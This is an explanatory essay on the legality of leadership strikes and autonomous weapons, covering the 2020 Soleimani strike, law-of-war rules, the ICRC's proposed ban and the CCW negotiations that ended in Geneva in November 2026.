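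On January 3, 2020, an American Reaper drone attacked two vehicles leaving Baghdad airport and killed ten people. One was Qassem Soleimani, the general who led the Quds Force, which runs the Revolutionary Guards' operations abroad. Another was Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis, deputy head of a group of militias that was formally part of Iraq's security forces.

American officials gave different justifications for the strike. In public, President Donald Trump and others said Soleimani had been planning imminent attacks on Americans. Trump said four embassies had been at risk, although Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he had seen no specific evidence of that. In its letter to the Security Council five days after the strike, the US relied mostly on past attacks by Iran and Iranian-backed militias, and said it had meant to deter further attacks.

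Agnès Callamard, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, examined the case in a report to the Human Rights Council that summer. She found no evidence that Soleimani had been planning a specific imminent attack that required immediate action. The earlier attacks had ended, and a state may not use force simply to retaliate. Iraq had not consented to the strike, so the United States also owed Iraq a justification. Callamard concluded that, on the evidence the United States had provided, the strike violated the UN Charter and the deaths were arbitrary killings under human rights law.

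The State Department dismissed the report as dishonest and accused her of whitewashing Soleimani's record. The more serious reply is that a series of smaller attacks can amount to one continuing armed attack, in which case a state need not wait for the next one before responding. This claim had some factual basis, since rockets had killed an American contractor in Iraq a week before the strike on Soleimani. But the United States still had to show that killing him was necessary to stop the attacks, and it published little evidence of that.

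Some lawyers also argue that the law of war applied from the first missile, because any use of force between two states starts an armed conflict. Soleimani, a serving general, would then have been a lawful target. Callamard worried that this would let a state escape the stricter human rights rules just by attacking. Her worry is reasonable, although the Charter violation would remain even if the argument were right. The argument is also a weaker justification for killing al-Muhandis, an official of a country that the United States was supposed to be helping.

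The dispute was about evidence of Iran's plans and about Iraq's consent, so a more capable aircraft would not have resolved it. The Reaper's crew had no trouble finding or hitting the cars. In response to the strike, Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq on January 8. A few hours later, its air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner by mistake, killing all 176 people on board.

### What can change while a weapon waits

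Attackers must follow three main rules even when the war and the target are lawful. They must distinguish combatants from civilians. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage". And they must take feasible precautions, which include checking the target, choosing a method that limits civilian harm, and cancelling the attack if it becomes clear that the attack would break either of the other two rules. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these rules most fully. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined it, but many of its rules bind them as customary law.

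Proportionality allows more bystander deaths when the target is more important, so an attacker has a reason to exaggerate what killing the leader would achieve. The hope that the government will collapse is a poor basis for the calculation because it is neither concrete nor direct. Iran's government, for example, kept fighting after Khamenei died.

The estimate of civilian harm also goes out of date. Suppose planners have confirmed that a leader is alone in a house, and that civilian visitors arrive at random, on average once every 12 hours. The chance that at least one has come is 1 − e^(−T/12) after T hours, or 28 percent after 4 hours and 94 percent after 34. Some visitors will have left by then, but the planners' count is almost useless unless somebody has kept watching.

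A remote crew may see a family arrive and call off the attack. Software that counts people could also abort if it detected too many, but it would miss anyone indoors. Crews miss people indoors too, but they can ask a source or wait for another day.

Recognising surrender is even harder for an autonomous weapon. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island were able to surrender to a Pioneer drone because its operators on a US battleship could see them on video. If an aircraft had no data link, no operator would see the surrender, and its software would have to recognise a white flag or raised hands. A leader may also surrender by telephone or through another government, which no camera would detect.

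Additional Protocol I protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender and stops fighting, and it doesn't make that protection depend on the type of weapon used. Some military lawyers doubt that anyone can surrender to an aircraft, since it can't take prisoners, but that view looks wrong under this rule. In 2007 a US military lawyer told an Apache helicopter crew in Iraq that two men who were trying to surrender couldn't do so to an aircraft, and the crew killed them, according to a military log that WikiLeaks released.

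The legal protection of wounded people matters most for an aircraft that carries several weapons. If the first missile leaves the leader unconscious, attackers may not lawfully fire a second one to kill him. Software could break this rule if it treats a person still visible after the explosion as a sign that the attack failed. A loitering munition avoids the problem because it can attack only once.

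A cruise missile also cannot detect people who arrive at the target after launch, and nobody thinks cruise missiles are unlawful for that reason. Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly make this comparison for a short flight to a military headquarters. But the missile flies for about an hour, while an autonomous aircraft could wait for more than a day and then attack at a place that no planner had examined. The duty to cancel an attack also has little effect if the attacker has arranged for nobody to see the reason for cancelling.

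### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks or radar stations. They could not attack civilian objects that become lawful targets because of how they are used, which may include a house where a leader is directing a war.

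One practical argument for the ban is that software may be unable to tell who is a lawful target or notice a surrender. Better software could weaken this argument. ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds makes a moral argument that an algorithm should not determine who lives or dies, and says better technology can't resolve this objection, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

Hinds's argument only partly applies to a leadership strike, because people have already chosen the leader by name and the software only has to determine whether the person in view is that leader. The argument applies fully if the software mistakes a stranger for the leader, because no human decided that the stranger should die.

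Russia sees no convincing reason for new prohibitions. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said that existing law already covers these weapons, that they could reduce harm to civilians in war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. The claim about civilians may prove true of weapons that target radars or artillery, but there is no public evidence yet that it is true of those that target a person.

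A ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons would also rule out some attacks that endanger few civilians, such as those on soldiers in a trench with no civilians nearby. A state at war will be reluctant to give up such attacks. A ban limited to individuals in cities would restrict it less, but the ICRC has not proposed one, and belligerents would keep disputing where a city ends.

Existing law is also weak when a machine kills the wrong person. Hinds told NPR that the commander remains accountable, but prosecutors usually have to prove what a commander intended or knew. Someone who launched a well-tested weapon may not have known that it would attack a stranger. Researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues in the Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] “AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) that current international proposals fail to close this gap for weapons without a link to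 an operator. The state that launched the weapon would still be responsible under international law, but that might lead only to compensation, and states seldom pay it.

### Three years of drafting

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries declared themselves ready to negotiate from the draft in September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later.

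The experts met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted their report on September 4, 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and fatally engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) had urged states not to weaken the draft's description, which it called workable and principled.

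Aurel Sari thinks the new wording leaves important questions open (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts covered only parts that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the adopted text covers parts "operating together". The adopted text could therefore cover a whole network. In a leadership strike, for example, one sensor might find the leader's car, software elsewhere might confirm the match, and an aircraft might attack. Sari suggests that states might then have to legally review the sensor and the software as parts of a weapon. The chairman said the change made no real difference.

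Supporters of a treaty had mixed feelings about the report. Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had made fundamental changes at the last minute and had important paragraphs deleted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the text understates the progress but is a sufficient basis for negotiations.

Turkey, which makes armed drones, accepted the report but read it narrowly. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate said the references to human judgement and control create no new legal standard. On Turkey's reading, they also do not require constant direct human control, and a weapon could act autonomously within limits that a person had approved beforehand. A government could use that reading to defend sending out an aircraft with a leader's description and permission to search one district.

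### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's review conference opened on November 16. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft binding protocol within a year. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026) describes both plans in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* and reports that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject on October 29.

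Support for a treaty was broad, but sources describe it differently. Stop Killer Robots published its account under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, while Jurist, a legal news service, describes the same 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Jurist's looser description is probably safer, because Stop Killer Robots campaigns for a treaty.

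Russia held up the conference on the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Two European Union diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

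The countries seeking rules gave up a lot in the last night's drafts. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal changed from a "framework protocol" to a protocol, then to an instrument presumed to be a protocol, and then to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the text was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 they were gone. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries seeking rules gave ground because they feared leaving with nothing.

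The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which the expert group will work on in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". Løvold, who wants a treaty, calls it a non-committal process that gives Russia and the United States a veto over any later move to binding rules. The two descriptions are compatible, since the group now has an instrument to write and any member can still stop it from becoming law.

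### What the draft rules would mean for a leadership strike

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of December 18, 2025 is the most detailed public draft of the limits. The experts changed it before adopting their report, so it shows what many states were willing to discuss rather than what they accepted.

US policy leaves open whether naming a leader before launch counts as selecting the target. The December draft settles this by treating a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself as autonomous even if a person has set the "parameters of the target(s)". A manufacturer therefore could not avoid the rules on the grounds that a general had supplied the leader's name.

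The description adopted in September may also cover an aircraft that waits for human approval, because the description is based on what the system can do. If the aircraft has a setting that lets it attack alone, it could count as an autonomous weapon even on a flight when a crew approves every shot. US policy has a similar effect because it requires senior review of aircraft with such a setting.

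The December draft would have had states limit the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks a weapon could make on its own. Those limits are directly relevant to an aircraft meant to wait for 34 hours, though the draft gave no figures. It would not have required a data link. States were to make sure that people could deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it could destroy or disable itself. An aircraft that shut down after a set period could meet that condition even if no one could recall it.

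The December draft also called on states to restrict these weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this would rule out attacking a leader in a courtyard, since a person is not an object. But the restriction was one of several measures that states "should" take, and a government could argue that the drafters meant any lawful military target.

| Target of an autonomous weapon | Existing law of war | December 2025 draft | ICRC proposal |
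|---|---|---|---|
| Military command bunker | Lawful if the attack meets the three main rules | Allowed within limits | Allowed |
| House where the leader directs the war | Lawful on the same conditions | Unclear | Prohibited |
| Leader walking in the open | Lawful if the leader is a legitimate target, on the same conditions | Apparently excluded | Prohibited |

The ICRC proposal would therefore prohibit attacks on a leader who has moved since launch, for which autonomous engagement is supposed to be most useful. It would have much less effect on strikes against bunkers, because a state could say that it was attacking the bunker and that the leader happened to be inside. That claim would be hard to disprove. However, an ordinary missile could also carry out such a strike.

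Countries that want a ban sooner could write a treaty outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. It would bind only the countries that joined. The United States, Russia and Israel stayed out of both earlier treaties and resisted binding rules in Geneva. Such a treaty could still make it harder for them to buy parts or use allies' bases. The American company Textron stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, partly because of political pressure. But in 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells from its stocks.
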